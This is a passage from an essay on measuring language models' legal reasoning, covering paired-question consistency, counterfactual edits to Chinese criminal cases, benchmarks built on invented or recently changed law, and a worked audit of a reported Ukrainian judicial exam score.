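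Paired questions need their own score, because accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model gets both versions right. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) uses consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every version right. For pairs, if accuracy *a* is at least 50%, consistency is between 2*a* − 1 and *a*, so a model with 80% accuracy could get both versions right in 60% to 80% of pairs. If the correct answer is "guilty" for one version of each pair and "not guilty" for the other, a model that always answers "guilty" has 50% accuracy and zero consistency.

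Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built 11,478 pairs of this kind from Chinese criminal cases, covering 261 charges. Each pair has one version in which the facts establish the charge and another in which one decisive condition, such as an element of the offence or the defendant's culpability, has been changed so that the facts no longer establish the charge. A language model helped write the changed versions, and criminal lawyers inspected a sample.

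Their results also show that a model can improve on pairs while becoming more likely to accept unsupported charges. Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, had a macro F1 score of 70.6 on the test pairs, which rose to 98.9 after ordinary training on other pairs. Wang and colleagues also gave it 200 cases from another collection, each in four versions: the full facts, a shorter but sufficient account, an account without the decisive support, and a bare accusation. In the last two versions, which don't support the charge, the model wrongly found it established 63.0% of the time before training and 96.5% after.

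The trained model may have learned to recognise traces of the editing, which is the kind of shortcut Wang and colleagues suspect. It may also have learned to look for a fact that clears the defendant instead of checking that the evidence supports every element of the charge. A model that does this could convict on a bare accusation, which contains no such fact. A near-perfect score on pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model applies the rule if it was trained on pairs made the same way.

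Researchers also need edits that should make no difference, such as moving BusinessMart's factory. Otherwise a model that changes its answer after every edit will look sensitive to the law. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of edit on Chinese criminal law. When an edit should have changed which statutes applied, GPT-5.2 scored 0.743 for changing its answer and 0.691 for naming the right statutes. Their first measure gives credit for any change, even to a wrong answer.

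When given additional misleading material that should have made no difference, such as fabricated authority or an instruction to reach a certain verdict, GPT-5.2 named exactly the same statutes as before in only 6% of cases. This figure exaggerates its instability, because the additions were designed to mislead and a single extra statute counts as a change. But it shows that the 0.743 could partly reflect a general tendency to change answers.

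### Recent and invented law

A model cannot have memorised a rule that did not exist when it was trained. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, therefore invented simple statutes. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, did poorly even on straightforward questions about them.

*HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses harder rules, some fictional and others adapted from Chinese criminal law and a university's reimbursement policy. Many of its 1,379 problems require working out which rule governs or how several rules combine, and a proof-checking program confirmed the answers. The 16 model configurations tested averaged 53.9% accuracy, and the best, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 66.0%. The OpenAI and Google models were smaller versions, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do much better.

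The models averaged 79% on problems about how one rule relates to another, such as which takes priority, but 44% on problems that required selecting the governing rule. The selection problems used about 26 rules each, compared with seven for the others, so the number of rules may explain much of the gap. Turning on reasoning raised MiniMax-M3's score from 50.3% to 61.9%, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's only from 51.3% to 51.9%. The prompt included the rules, so MiniMax-M3's gain probably came from applying them better, not from recalling more law.

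Examiners can also generate new questions for every test. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) proposes this so that models have no fixed set to memorise. A model could still learn the template behind the questions, much as Qwen3-8B may have learned how the criminal-law pairs were made.

Real changes in the law make more realistic questions. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on Indian contract law. The model answered all 20 questions correctly in two categories of established doctrine, but only seven of ten on amendments from 2018 and related developments. Three errors are not many, and GPT-5.2 could have learned the 2018 amendments in training. Its errors may therefore show that it defaulted to the older law, which would be a problem of recall. A question can rule out memory of the rule only if the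 law is newer than the model.

Such questions are scarce and soon go out of date. Jung and colleagues note that South Korea's Supreme Court issued only 498 full-bench decisions between 1993 and 2023, and few of those would make good exam questions. Once a new decision enters the training data, a question about it tests memory again. Benchmarks therefore need to give the date of the law they use, but most do not. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found 44 benchmarks whose answers cite statutes. Only 10 date every question, and 9 identify the version of the statute.

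### Auditing one score

Suppose a company reports that GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% on questions from the Ukrainian judicial exam. The score comes from 400 of the questions that passed Ovcharov's filter. GPT-5.6 scored 52.4% on the same 400 without the stems, so the stems added 43.4 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

The 43.4-point gain is net of any questions that went from right to wrong when the stem was added. GPT-5.6 got 4.2% of the complete questions wrong, so at most 4.2% can have changed in that direction, and between 43.4% and 47.6% went from wrong to right. This is good evidence that the model used the stems and could not have reached 95.8% from the options alone.

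The 43 points probably understate how often it needed the stem, because some of its option-only answers were lucky. By the usual guessing formula, it recognised the key in

(0.524 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.37

of the questions and guessed the other 16% correctly. Corrected in the same way, its score with the stems is 0.94, so the gap widens to about 0.58.

Neither gap measures reasoning. Once the stem of the original Ukrainian question gives the child's age, a model that has memorised Article 31 can recall the answer. A stem could also lead a model to recall the published question and its key. The gain from the stem therefore includes recalled answers as well as any reached by applying a rule.

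The size of the gap also depends a lot on which questions are used. On the discarded Ukrainian questions, GPT-5.6 scored 96.0% with the stems and 78.9% without them, a gap of 17 points. For the whole bank, the gap would be roughly 35 points. On LEXam's four-option questions it was 58 points, even though the model got more of those questions wrong. That gap is more than three times as large as the one on the discarded questions, but GPT-5.6 surely doesn't reason three times as well about Swiss law as about questions that Haiku could guess.

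A report on this exam should include the following figures, many of which do not yet exist for GPT-5.6.

| Figure to report | GPT-5.6 on the Ukrainian exam |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with the question, and how the questions were selected | 95.8% of 400 retained questions |
| Accuracy from the options alone, averaged over all four key positions | 50.2% |
| Accuracy on discarded questions, with and without the stem | 96.0% and 78.9% |
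| Range over five prompt wordings, with and without the stem | 95.7–96.3% and 46.3–52.4% |
| Date of the question bank | July 2024 |
| Variation between repeated runs | No figure |
| Share of hidden distractors reproduced word for word | No figure |
| Accuracy with the governing law supplied, and with it altered | No figure |
| Share of answers that are correct and cite the right authority | No figure |
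| Share of one-fact pairs with both versions right | No figure |
| Option-only accuracy of lawyers and of people without legal training | No figure |

Repeated runs matter because a model can give different answers to the same legal question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), three models were inconsistent on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of 500 questions. The total score can stay stable even when individual answers change, as happened when Ovcharov reran the two Claude models.

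Some of the missing figures would be easy to get. Ovcharov has released the questions and answer key, and his search has already matched many of the keys to Ukrainian legislation. Some of those matches are only short phrases or numbers, but for many of the rest, a program could attach the matching article to the question. Lawyers would then need to check that it was the right article. Writing one-fact pairs would take them longer because they would have to work out a new answer for every changed fact.
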